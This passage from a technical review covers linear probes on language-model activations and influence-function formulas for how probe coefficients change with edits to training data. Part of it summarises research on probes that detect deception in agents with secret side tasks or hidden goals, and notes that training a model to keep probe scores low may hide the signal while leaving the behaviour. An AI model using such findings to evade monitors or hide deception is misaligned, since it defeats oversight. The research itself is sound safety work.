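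Training the probe on as few as 160 questions gave robust results, and 2,560 questions did as well as the full training set. But correctness doesn't seem to have a single direction. Probes trained on the smaller datasets predicted decently on the same kind of question, yet their directions were mostly at right angles to one another. The trivia probe may also be partly predicting abstention, since some models answered "I don't know", which counted as incorrect, and those questions had some of the lowest scores.

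The poor result on GSM8K is therefore a failure to transfer from trivia to mathematics. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes directly on mathematics and coding problems. They took the activation from one of the last tokens of the chat template, before the model had written anything, and chose the token, layer and penalty by cross-validation. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, the AUROC averaged 0.84 over three sets of problems.

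Linear probes did worse when the model reasoned for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort and took a majority vote over five answers to each problem. They compared the linear probe with a small neural network trained on the same activations:

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe (AUROC) | Neural probe (AUROC) |
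|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the information is still in the activations at high effort but is harder to extract with a linear classifier. The evidence for the decline is stronger than for this explanation. When they predicted how often the model would solve each of about 4,000 competition problems, the rank correlation between the linear probe's predictions and the actual success rates fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. But the neural probe did worse than the linear one at every effort level and reached only 0.11 at high effort. The AUROC of 0.76 may be partly luck, since the model failed on few problems and one of the three datasets in the average, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems.

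Long reasoning could plausibly make the outcome harder to predict, because the activation comes before thousands of tokens in which the model can find or lose the solution. Ashok and May also report that their probes did worse on longer outputs, but the correlation was only about −0.06.

### Tool calls and lies

Some decisions seem to be predictable before a long stretch of reasoning begins. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a reasoning model will call an external tool, such as a search function, or reply without one. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, the larger of which, When2Call, has nearly 4,000 test examples. A logistic probe on the activation just before the first reasoning token predicted this choice with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

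About 5% of the way through the reasoning, the AUROC dropped, but it was close to 1 by the end. The probe's predictions before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, either the early prediction was wrong or the model changed what it was going to do while it reasoned, and the agreement rate doesn't show which.

Lies are harder to study, because the label depends on what the model believes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to detect strategic deception. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) adopt a technique from that work. After each action by an AI agent, they append a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and an answer, then apply the probe to the resulting activations. They compare the scores for "Yes" and "No" to remove whatever the two have in common.

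Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that contradicts an earlier part of the transcript. They tested the probes on agents with a secret side task. The strongest probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language model that monitored the agent's actions as text. These probes combine several layers and many tokens non-linearly, so the result doesn't show how well a single logistic regression would do. Almost all of the training transcripts came from other models, so the probes learned mainly from falsehoods that the probed model had read rather than written.

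### What a good score has to beat

The easiest check on a probe's accuracy is to compare it with the base rate. GPT-OSS-20B solves 92% of the problems at high effort, so a rule that always predicts success is 92% accurate. The AUROC of that rule is only 0.5, which is one reason to report AUROC. But AUROC doesn't show how many of the flagged answers would be false positives if the behaviour is rare. If 1% of answers are harmful and a probe flags 90% of them along with 5% of the harmless ones, only about 15% of the flagged answers are harmful.

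A precision-recall curve shows this problem because it plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of harmful answers caught. For random scores, the area under the curve equals the base rate. He and Jiralerspong (2026, *Context-Answer Metamodels*) used this area to test predictions of four groups of behaviours in Qwen3.5-9B, including self-harm and deception. They first forecast the answer's average activation from the prompt, then applied a logistic probe, trained on real answers, to that forecast. The best version of this method beat a probe applied directly to the prompt in all four groups, although some gains were small.

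The text of the prompt is a more demanding baseline. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probes with the length of the question and with a linear classifier on TF-IDF features, which count the words in a text and give more weight to rare ones. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a logistic regression on embeddings, lists of 3,072 numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes from each question. The better text-only result in each case was:

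| Study | Questions | Model | Probe (AUROC) | Text only (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Mathematics | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Trivia, as in training | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Cities, after training on trivia | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.66 |

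In the second row, question length alone predicts success better than the probe does. On trivia, the text classifier outperformed the probe for five of the six models. The text classifier is a logistic regression, which is usually stronger than the difference of means used for the probe, so a logistic probe might have done as well. Even so, the topic of a question is clearly a strong predictor of whether a model will answer it correctly.

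The probes mostly did better than the text classifiers when the questions changed. This suggests that the text classifiers had learned which trivia topics were difficult, which helps little with questions about cities. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting which capabilities a query requires, which is a property of the text. On 220 queries with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were 79% accurate, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used only the text.

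How much the activations add also depends on the behaviour. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, activations predicted correct answers 2.4 percentage points better than the best text baseline, a difference within the noise. They added 7.4 points when predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up. The paper's explanation is that a refusal is the model's own decision, so the activations must contain it at some stage, whereas correctness also depends on facts about the world that the model may not represent.

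A text baseline could be quite strong for the tool-call probes. Some When2Call prompts offer no tools, and a model is unlikely to call a tool it doesn't have. The other benchmark combines one collection in which the tools suit the request with another in which they don't, so a classifier could use any difference in style between the collections.

Difficulty can also explain much of a correctness probe's success. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to predict difficulty ratings based on students' results on competition problems, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. For the model's own success rate on the same problems, the correlations were 0.40 to 0.64. However, the probe for the model's success predicted its failures better than the difficulty ratings did, so the probe isn't just measuring how hard people find a problem. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*,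 the activations added only about 0.05 to the AUROC once the baseline included features of the question.

Comparing several answers to the same question removes differences in question difficulty. A probe on the prompt can't rank these answers because it gives them all the same score, so the same paper used activations from the start of the answer, before the model had stated its result. Across 73 held-out pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the probe ranked the right one higher 74% of the time (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline.

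Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept the text the same. They compared two versions of a model that both deny having a particular hidden goal, though one of them has it. One of their non-linear probes distinguished the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, which no classifier could do from the text. The two versions have different weights, so the probe might have detected a difference unrelated to lying, but this is less likely because it was not trained to tell these versions apart.

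### From predicting to causing

None of these comparisons shows that the model uses the probe direction. Suppose an activation has two coordinates that are always equal, x = (z, z), where z is 1 if the model will refuse and −1 if it will comply, and the later layers use only the second coordinate. A probe with β = (1, 0) predicts every refusal, but deleting its direction leaves the second coordinate, and therefore the behaviour, unchanged. A probe with β = (1, 1) makes the same predictions, but deleting its direction sets both coordinates to zero and leaves the later layers with no signal to refuse or comply.

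More generally, let m(x) be the model's margin for the behaviour, such as the difference between its scores for two possible answers, and let g be the gradient of m at x. Deleting the direction β changes the margin by approximately

Δm ≈ −(x·β/‖β‖²)(g·β).

The probe's accuracy depends on x·β, while the effect of the deletion also depends on g·β. The fitting procedure does not use g, so a probe can score perfectly on held-out data even if the deletion has no causal effect. Testing for a causal effect requires intervening on the activations and running the model again.

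In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied logistic probes to models that judge which of two chatbot answers is better. The probes agreed with the majority of human raters at an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of roughly 0.8. The researchers then deleted the probe direction from the last token's activation after every layer and scored the models' own verdicts again. In five models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, the F1 of those verdicts changed by at most 0.03, and where it changed visibly, it rose.

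Maiya and colleagues take this as evidence that the models don't use the direction when they judge. They suggest that many directions may predict preferences about equally well and that a probe finds only one of them. They also took the activations at a token that already stated a choice, so the probe may have detected whether the stated choice seemed right, which may not be what leads the model to choose.

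The result is a little weaker than it looks because the probe was trained on human preference labels, not the model's own verdicts. The F1 score can also stay the same while individual verdicts change, if about as many become right as become wrong.

Tiwari and colleagues instead counted individual changes. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct answered "True" or "False" to each factual statement under the instruction to deceive. Their main probe, the truth probe without a λ, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

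To examine the direction in more detail, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ Σ_i f_i d_i.

The dictionary had 16,384 features. If d_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is how strongly that feature is active, the probe's score is approximately Σ_i f_i (β·d_i), up to a constant.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by |β·d_i|, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe direction. They also ranked them by the gradient of the model's margin between "True" and "False" with respect to f_i, which measures how sensitive the answer is to the feature. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Chance would give fewer than one, so the rankings are related, but the answer is most sensitive to a largely different set of features from those most closely aligned with the probe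 direction. The overlap was between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features.

They then subtracted selected features from the activation at layer 20 and let the model continue. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing probe-only features flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips don't come from garbled output.

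Further runs with 16 features at a time, averaged over five random seeds, complicate the picture:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features with the largest gradients flipped no more answers than those closest to the probe direction. The 12% overlap is therefore between two lists, neither of which is a good guide to what changes the model's answers.

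The first row is perhaps the most informative. Tiwari and colleagues chose its features by their contribution to the score, which depends on f_i as well as on β·d_i, and removing them flipped more answers than removing any other set. Deleting the entire probe direction flipped 18.1%. So this probe's direction has a causal effect, and the features that contribute most to its score account for much of it. The coefficients alone are not enough to identify those features, because they don't reflect how active each feature is.

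The gap between shared and probe-only features also narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%, while random features stayed at 1%. Shared features still had the largest effect, but the headline figures of up to 27% against 6% probably overstate the difference.

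The shared features seem to push the model towards answering "True" whether or not a statement is true, so the flips also don't show control over honesty. In a run with 800 statements, removing the features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

These results all come from one model and one layer. Tiwari and colleagues tried to extend the method to a probe for code that cheats on its tests, but the autoencoder preserved only 26% of that probe's score, so removing features could not show what the probe relied on.

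Another way to intervene is to add a direction to the activations. Esakkiraja and colleagues added the difference in mean activations between prompts with and without a tool call, multiplied by a constant. At the strongest settings, with reasoning switched on, this stopped 11% to 58% of tool calls and produced calls in 21% to 79% of cases where the model had made none. A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect isn't due to disturbing the activations in general.

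However, they added the difference of means, not the coefficients of their logistic probe. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found these two directions almost at right angles in another model, so a causal effect of one is little evidence for a causal effect of the other. The interventions were also large. The weakest setting for Qwen3-4B moved the activations four times the distance between the two class means and flipped 6% to 16% of decisions with reasoning on. The strongest moved them twelve times that distance, well outside the range in which the model normally decides. The experiment shows that moving activations along this direction can push the model into or out of a tool call, but it is weaker evidence that the model's ordinary decisions depend on the direction.

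### When prediction is enough

For many of the uses above, a forecast doesn't need to identify a cause. If a probe's score reliably accompanies a refusal, an operator can act on the score even if deleting β would change nothing. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose a model for each problem, weighing the chance of success against cost. On the MATH collection of competition problems, this matched the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. Ashok and May's early exit and a monitor that passes suspicious answers to a human reviewer also need only correct predictions.

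These uses work only if the relationship between the score and the behaviour holds on new prompts. The weak results on GSM8K show that it can fail when the subject changes. It could also fail if a developer trained the language model to keep the probe's score low, because the model might lose a by-product of the behaviour and keep the behaviour itself. A probe whose direction has a causal effect may be somewhat safer in this respect, but even then the model may not rely on that direction much. Deleting the direction of Tiwari and colleagues' probe left more than 80% of the answers unchanged.

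To delete a behaviour, steer the model, or name the neurons or features responsible, an analyst needs an intervention test as well as accurate predictions. The test must use the same direction that the analyst intends to use. If a refit changes β, the result for the old direction may not hold for the new one, even when both probes make the same predictions, as the example with two equal coordinates shows.

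## The first-order formula for the shift in the coefficients

An analyst can measure how far a change in the training data moves β by refitting the probe and comparing the two sets of coefficients. The first-order formula estimates this shift without refitting, using only the activations, the labels, and the predictions p and Hessian H from the original fit. It also shows why some examples and directions matter much more than others.

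### Keeping the gradient at zero

At the fitted coefficients, the gradient of the training loss is zero. The derivation requires it to be zero again after the data change.

1. The analyst changes the data but keeps the old coefficients. The gradient is now some vector c. Since the gradient was zero before, c is exactly the amount by which the new data changed it.
2. Moving the coefficients by Δβ changes the gradient by about HΔβ, because the Hessian measures how fast the gradient changes with the coefficients.
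3. At the new minimum the two changes cancel, so c + HΔβ ≈ 0.
4. Solving for the shift gives

Δβ ≈ −H⁻¹c,

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H.

Step 2 is approximate because it treats the curvature of the loss as constant between the old and new coefficients, and because it uses the Hessian computed on the original data.

The implicit function theorem states when this reasoning is valid for small changes. Let t be the fraction of the change that has taken place, so that t = 0 is the original training set and t = 1 the changed one. When an analyst removes an example, for instance, its weight is 1 − t. Let G(β, t) be the gradient of the loss at stage t. The theorem has three conditions:

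- G is zero at the fitted coefficients when t = 0.
- G is continuously differentiable in both β and t near that point.
- H has an inverse.

Then for every t close enough to zero there is exactly one solution near the original coefficients. It moves smoothly with t, and its derivative at t = 0 is −H⁻¹ ∂G/∂t. The first-order shift is this derivative multiplied by the size of the change.

A logistic probe with an L2 penalty meets these conditions if the optimiser has converged. The penalty guarantees that H has an inverse. Without the penalty, H has no inverse when there are fewer examples than coordinates. If the optimiser stopped early, the gradient wasn't zero at the fitted coefficients, and a refit will also move them for reasons unrelated to the change in the data.

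The smoothness condition excludes some other linear classifiers, such as the linear support vector machine, whose loss has a kink. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained one to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, and the formula considerably overestimated the effect of removing a training image. When they replaced the kink with a tight curve in the formula, but still trained on the original loss, the estimated and actual effects had a correlation of 0.95.

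The theorem doesn't specify how small the change must be, so we can't use it to determine whether removing a whole example is small enough. Because of the penalty, the loss has exactly one minimum at every stage from t = 0 to t = 1, so the coefficients follow a smooth path from the old fit to the new one. The first-order shift approximates this path by its tangent line at t = 0, and its error depends on how much the path bends.

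### Removing, relabelling and moving an example

Each example contributes (p − y)x to the gradient. Removing it changes the gradient by −(p − y)x, and the two minus signs cancel:

Δβ ≈ +H⁻¹(p − y)x.

To first order, removing an example shifts the coefficients by H⁻¹ times the example's activation, scaled by the prediction error p − y. If the example was a refusal, p − y is negative and the new coefficients give that prompt a lower refusal score. If the probe had already predicted the refusal with near certainty, the coefficients hardly change. When an example is added, the shift has the opposite sign, and p comes from the old probe.

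Removing a prompt changes its own score by (p − y)xᵀH⁻¹x. *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu et al., 2023) describes this kind of expression as the prediction error times the prediction's variance. Removing a prompt therefore changes its score most when the model was both wrong and uncertain about it. For linear regression, the product is exact if one computes the variance from the remaining examples.

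Changing a label by Δy changes the gradient by −xΔy, so

Δβ ≈ +H⁻¹xΔy.

Here Δy is +1 if a compliance becomes a refusal and −1 if a refusal becomes a compliance. The formula doesn't include the prediction error. For a refusal that the probe predicted with a probability of 0.99, removing the example shifts the coefficients by −0.01 H⁻¹x, whereas relabelling it as a compliance shifts them by −H⁻¹x, a hundred times as much. Mislabelling an example can therefore shift the coefficients a lot even if removing it would barely change them.

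Moving the features by a small vector δ affects both factors in (p − y)x:

Δβ ≈ −H⁻¹[(p − y)δ + p(1 − p)(βᵀδ)x].

The first term arises because the old prediction error now multiplies a slightly different activation. The second term arises because the move changes the prompt's score by βᵀδ, which changes p and therefore the error. If δ is at right angles to β, the old probe gives the prompt the same score as before, so the second term is zero. The first term still shifts the coefficients unless the prediction error is zero.

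For a larger move, such as replacing a word, Koh and Liang calculate the example's gradient before and after instead of differentiating with respect to the features. If x′ is the new activation and p′ the old probe's prediction for it,

Δβ ≈ −H⁻¹[(p′ − y)x′ − (p − y)x].

This amounts to removing the old version and adding the new one. The change in wording doesn't have to be small, because the weight moves gradually from one version to the other. But the estimate can still be poor if the swap moves the coefficients far.

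The signs and scales in these formulas differ between papers. Koh and Liang average the loss over n examples and increase an example's weight, which introduces a minus sign and a factor of 1/n. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, sum the loss and remove the example, as we do here.

When one edit has several effects, their first-order shifts add. For example, if the analyst standardises the features again after removing a prompt, the total shift is the removal term plus a feature term for each remaining row. An edit can also change the penalty, and changing λ by Δλ shifts the coefficients by about −H⁻¹βΔλ. With an averaged loss and a fixed penalty α‖β‖², each removed example lowers λ by 2α, which adds 2αH⁻¹β to the shift.

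### Twenty prompts and one feature

Suppose a probe has one feature, no constant and no penalty. Ten prompts have x = +1, and the model refuses eight of them. Ten have x = −1, and it refuses two. The best fit assigns a refusal probability of 0.8 at x = +1 and 0.2 at x = −1, so

β = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.386.

Each prompt contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the Hessian, so H = 20 × 0.16 = 3.2. In one dimension, multiplying by H⁻¹ means dividing by 3.2.

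| Change | Change in the gradient, c | First-order shift | Shift after a refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel one refusal at x = +1 as a compliance | +1 | −0.313 | −0.288 |
| Remove one complying prompt at x = +1 | −0.8 | +0.250 | +0.288 |
| Move that prompt's feature from 1 to 1.1 instead | +0.102 | −0.0319 | −0.0318 |

The refits in the first two rows are easy to check. In the original data, 16 of the 20 prompts follow the pattern "refuse at +1, comply at −1". After the relabelling, 15 of 20 do, so β falls to ln(15/5) = 1.099. After the removal, 16 of 19 do, so β rises to ln(16/3) = 1.674.

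Although the two refits move β equally far, the formula overestimates the effect of relabelling by 9% and underestimates the effect of removal by 13%. According to the documentation of statsmodels, a Python library, one-step estimates for a deleted observation usually underestimate large changes. Here, H still includes the curvature contributed by the removed prompt.

In the third row, c is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.16 × 1.386 × 0.1 = 0.102. The complying prompt has moved further into the region where the probe predicts refusals, so it lowers the fitted β more than it did before. The move is small, and the formula is off by only about 0.3%.

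### Directions in which the data vary little

With many features, one can compute the shift separately along each of H's d perpendicular eigenvectors. If v is a unit eigenvector and h is the curvature of the loss along v, the coefficients move along v by −(c·v)/h. When the training activations hardly vary along v, h is only slightly larger than λ, so the same change in the gradient moves β much further than it would in a direction where the activations vary a lot. Koh and Liang describe H⁻¹ as a measure of the other training points' resistance. That resistance is low along v because moving β in this direction barely changes the other prompts' scores, so their losses barely rise.

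Suppose there are 100 prompts, each with p(1 − p) = 0.16, and two standardised coordinates with correlation 0.95. The variance is 1.95 along the direction in which both coordinates rise together and 0.05 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. With λ = 1, the curvatures are 16 × 1.95 + 1 = 32.2 and 16 × 0.05 + 1 = 1.8, so a gradient change of the same size moves the coefficients about 18 times as far in the low-variance direction.

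Removing an ordinary prompt has a less extreme effect, because its activation also has a small component in the low-variance direction, typically 0.22 against 1.40 in the other. The coefficients then move about three times as far in the low-variance direction as in the other. But errors from rounding or from a different token position need not be smaller where the data varies less, so a feature change δ of that kind can have the full effect.

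The training activations may also have no component in some directions. Removing or relabelling a prompt doesn't move β in those directions, because c is a multiple of that prompt's activation, but changing the prompt's features can. If the change δ is orthogonal to all the training activations, only the penalty limits how far β moves, and the coefficients shift by −(p − y)δ/λ. With a prediction error of 0.8 and λ = 0.1, β moves eight times as far as the activation did.

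Large shifts of this kind often make little difference to predictions. If new prompts resemble the training prompts, they too vary little along v, so their scores hardly depend on that part of β. Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*, gives an example from ordinary linear regression. The Longley data relate employment in the years 1947 to 1962 to six economic variables, and rounding errors in the last digit of those variables left only one significant digit of the coefficients stable. Cook measured how quickly such errors worsen the fit, judged by the likelihood. He got 0.18, far below the value of 2 that he uses as a reference for sensitivity, so the fit was stable despite the unstable coefficients. A shift in a probe's coefficients can still affect its predictions on a new kind of prompt that does vary along v.

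### When the model produces the labels

Rewording a training prompt without changing its meaning leaves a label such as "this request is harmful" as it was, so only x moves. For a behavioural label, rewording has two effects. It moves the activation, usually by a modest amount, and it may also change the model's answer. The total change in the prompt's gradient is

c = (p′ − y′)x′ − (p − y)x,

where y′ is the label after the model has answered the reworded prompt.

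In the example with twenty prompts, moving the complying prompt from x = 1 to x = 1.1 lowered β by 0.032. If the model refuses the reworded prompt, c is −0.997, the formula gives a shift of +0.311, and a refit gives +0.345. The flipped label reverses the direction of the shift and makes it more than ten times as large.

A model that always picks its most probable next word gives the same answer until the rewording crosses some boundary, and then gives a different one. The derivative of y with respect to x is zero on both sides of the boundary and undefined on it. An analyst who differentiates the coefficients with respect to the wording therefore gets only the effect of the change in the activation, however likely the answer is to flip. If one rewording in ten flips the answer, the average shift in the example is about +0.006, but β falls by 0.032 when the answer stays the same and rises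 by 0.345 when it flips. It makes more sense to run the model on the reworded prompt, record its answer and then use the formula for that case.

If the model samples its words at random, two runs on a prompt it refuses 60% of the time will disagree 48% of the time, and each disagreement shifts the coefficients by about H⁻¹x in either direction. The analyst can reduce these shifts by running the prompt repeatedly and using the share of refusals as y, since the loss also accepts fractional labels. With ten runs, one different answer changes y by 0.1. If the model's refusal probability π varies smoothly with the activation, averaging over many runs also makes the second effect smooth, and that effect then adds about H⁻¹x(∇π·δ) to the shift.

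A small change to an input can also move its activation a long way. Koh and Liang tried to flip predictions by altering training images so slightly that their 8-bit representation stayed the same. Their classifier was effectively a probe, a logistic regression on the features of a frozen image network, trained on 900 dogs and 900 fish. For each test image, they used the feature-change formula to choose an alteration, retrained the classifier and repeated this 100 times. Altering one training image flipped the prediction for 57% of the 591 test images that the classifier had got right, and altering ten flipped all but one. Measured in pixels, the altered images had moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but measured in the frozen network's features, they had moved by about the full average distance.

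Koh and Liang searched for these alterations deliberately, and random edits would presumably have far less effect. Still, a small edit to the input doesn't guarantee a small δ, so the analyst should measure δ before using a formula that assumes it is small.

### From coefficients to predictions

A new prompt with activation x* has its score changed by x*·Δβ. For the removal of training example i, this is

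Δs* ≈ (p_i − y_i) x*ᵀH⁻¹x_i,

and the predicted probability changes by about p*(1 − p*)Δs*. The product x*ᵀH⁻¹x_i measures how similar the two activations are, with extra weight on directions in which the training data vary little. If it is zero, removing the example leaves the new prompt's score unchanged to first order, even if the coefficients move a lot.

In the example with twenty prompts, removing a complying prompt at x = +1 should raise the refusal probability there by 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04, from 0.80 to 0.84. The refit gives 0.842. Relabelling a refusal should lower the probability by 0.05, from 0.80 to 0.75, which matches the refit exactly, even though the estimated shift in β was 9% too large. The match is exact because the fitted probability is the share of prompts that follow the pattern, so each relabelled prompt changes it by the same amount. This only happens with such a simple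 probe, but it shows that the formula's errors for coefficients and for predictions can differ.

Leaving out H⁻¹ can give the estimated effect of a training example the wrong sign. Koh and Liang used logistic regression to distinguish 1s from 7s and asked which training images helped to classify a particular 7. Pixel values are never negative, so the plain product x*·x_i is never negative either, and every training 7 appears to help. With H⁻¹ included, many training 7s were harmful.

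The formula can also reveal that a prediction depends on a few training examples when this is hard to see in the coefficients. Koh and Liang predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, using a logistic regression with 127 features and about 20,000 training patients. Only three of the 24 children under ten in the data had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the other 21, so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The coefficient for being a child did not stand out, since 14 other features had larger ones. By the formula, however, each of the four training children had 30 to 40 times as much influence on the prediction for a misclassified child as any other patient.

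### An estimate of sampling variance

The training prompts are only one sample of the prompts that an analyst might have collected. The bootstrap estimates how much β would vary across samples by drawing rows from the training table at random, with replacement, and refitting each time. A row may appear twice or not at all, so it has a random weight w_i with a mean of 1 and a variance close to 1. Write g_i = (p_i − y_i)x_i for the row's gradient. The first-order formula gives the effect of all the weights without a refit:

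Δβ ≈ −H⁻¹ Σ_i (w_i − 1)g_i.

If the weights are independent with variance 1, the covariance matrix of this shift is

V = H⁻¹(Σ_i g_i g_iᵀ)H⁻¹.

Statisticians call this the sandwich estimator, because the squared gradients lie between two copies of H⁻¹. Rubinstein and Hopkins list the bootstrap and the jackknife, which omits one example at a time, among the methods that depend on quickly estimating the effects of removing examples.

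In the example with twenty prompts, 16 prompts have a prediction error of 0.2 and four have an error of 0.8. The squared gradients sum to 16 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64 = 3.2, so V = 3.2/3.2² = 0.3125. The standard error is the square root of V, 0.56, and an approximate 95% interval for β runs from 0.29 to 2.48. Relabelling one prompt moved β by about half a standard error, so the choice of the twenty prompts creates more uncertainty about β than that relabelling does.

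For a new prompt, the variance of the score is x*ᵀVx*. This variance can be small even when individual coefficients have large variances, because errors in correlated coefficients may cancel. It is therefore more useful than the diagonal of V for assessing a probe used only as a monitor.

The formula assumes that rows are independent, but paired or reworded prompts are not. If each of the twenty prompts appears twice, H and the sum of squared gradients both double, so the estimated variance halves even though the copies add no information. Summing the gradients within each group of related rows, then squaring the sums, restores the correct value of 0.3125.

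V measures the spread of the penalised coefficients but not how far the penalty pulls them towards zero, so a very large λ gives a small variance and a poor estimate of the unpenalised direction. V may also be too small when a probe with thousands of coordinates fits its training set almost perfectly, because the training errors p − y are then smaller than the errors on new prompts.

### Origins in robust statistics

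In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) treated an estimator as a function of the data distribution and studied its first derivative. This derivative, the influence function, measures how adding a tiny amount of data at a chosen point changes the estimate. Koh and Liang point to a similar idea in Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife (1972).

*Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) introduced what is now known as Cook's distance, a single number that summarises how far the coefficients of a linear regression move when one observation is removed. The exact coefficients after the removal can be calculated from the full fit. In the Longley data, the year 1951 had the largest distance, and removing it moved the coefficients to the edge of their 35% confidence region. The year 1956 had the largest residual relative to its standard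 error, but removing it had much less effect, so checking only for badly predicted observations would have missed the most influential one.

In *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, Pregibon (1981) extended the approach to logistic regression, whose fits he found extremely sensitive to outlying responses and extreme feature values. Well-designed software already has the quantities needed for the diagnostics after fitting. His one-step estimates also adjust the Hessian for the removed example. According to *The LOGISTIC Procedure*, the statistical package SAS uses one-step estimates for its deletion diagnostics.

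In 1986, Cook allowed any smooth change to the model, including changes to the weights and the explanatory variables, and differentiated the zero-gradient condition as above. He thought Hampel's influence curve might be "more of a hindrance than a help" for this purpose, because it requires working through the distribution of the data. Koh and Liang brought the method into wider use in machine learning. Earlier work had mostly involved small tables, such as one with 24 rows and 10 coefficients, but they fitted a logistic regression with 7,840 coefficients to 55,000 images of handwritten digits. Their estimates of the effects of removing single images closely matched the effects measured by retraining.

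### The cost of the computation

For n examples and d coordinates, building H takes about nd² multiplications, and factorising it so that H⁻¹ is easy to apply takes about d³/3. With 2,000 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, these steps take roughly 34 billion and 23 billion multiplications, which a modern laptop can do in seconds. Storing H in double precision takes 134 megabytes. Calculating the shift from removing any one prompt then takes another 17 million multiplications, so calculating it for each of the 2,000 prompts takes about 90 billion in total, including building and factorising H. As Rubinstein and Hopkins note, H needs to be inverted only once for all the examples, and adding the shifts for individual examples gives a first estimate of the shift from removing any group.

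Refitting doesn't take much computation either. An optimiser that calculates the gradient 100 times needs about 1.6 billion multiplications, so 2,000 refits would take about 36 times as many multiplications as the formula. The saving is worthwhile but not decisive, and the refits give the true shifts. An analyst who deletes a single prompt or corrects a handful of labels can just refit the probe. The formula is more useful for screening thousands of possible edits or for finding out why β moved.

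If memory is short, the analyst doesn't have to store H. Koh and Liang use conjugate gradients, an iterative method that solves Hu = v using only products of H with a vector. For a probe, each product takes two passes through the table of activations. For one new prompt, the analyst solves Hu = x* once. Multiplying u·x_i by training prompt i's prediction error then gives the effect that removing prompt i has on the prediction for the new prompt.

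When there are fewer examples than coordinates, one can work with a smaller matrix. Sun and Valaee (2026), in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, describe the coefficients through one multiplier per training example. A penalised logistic probe already has this form, with the multipliers (y_i − p_i)/λ. Removing an example sets its multiplier to zero, so the analyst has to solve only for the changes in the others. The size of the problem depends on the number of remaining examples, and it shrinks as the analyst removes more of them. For a logistic probe with λ above zero, the same saving follows from an exact matrix identity,

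H⁻¹v = (1/λ)[v − Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λD⁻¹)⁻¹Xv],

where X is the table of activations and D is a diagonal matrix with the values p_i(1 − p_i). The only matrix to invert has n rows and n columns.

With Tsatsos's 450 training prompts and 4,096 coordinates, the smaller matrix has about 83 times fewer entries than H and takes about 750 times fewer operations to factorise. Building XXᵀ takes nine times fewer operations than building H, and the analyst can reuse XXᵀ for every set of removed prompts.

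Sun and Valaee's derivation requires a positive λ and linearly independent training rows, a condition that duplicated prompts would violate. They tested the method on linear approximations of two image networks, each with far more parameters than its 2,000 training images. The dual form was generally faster than the original and estimated the retrained parameters about as accurately. With 20,000 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, the original form would be faster, because XXᵀ would have about 24 times as many entries as H.

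## When the first-order formula is accurate and when it fails

The first-order formula accounts for how removing an example changes the gradient, but it keeps the old Hessian, which still includes that example's curvature. It therefore tends to underestimate the shift in the coefficients, sometimes by 1% and sometimes by a factor of five or more. The error depends mainly on the number of examples per feature, the penalty λ, and the number of examples removed.

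### The Newton step and leverage

A Newton step replaces the old Hessian with H_new, the Hessian of the remaining examples:

Δβ ≈ H_new⁻¹ Σ (p_i − y_i)x_i,

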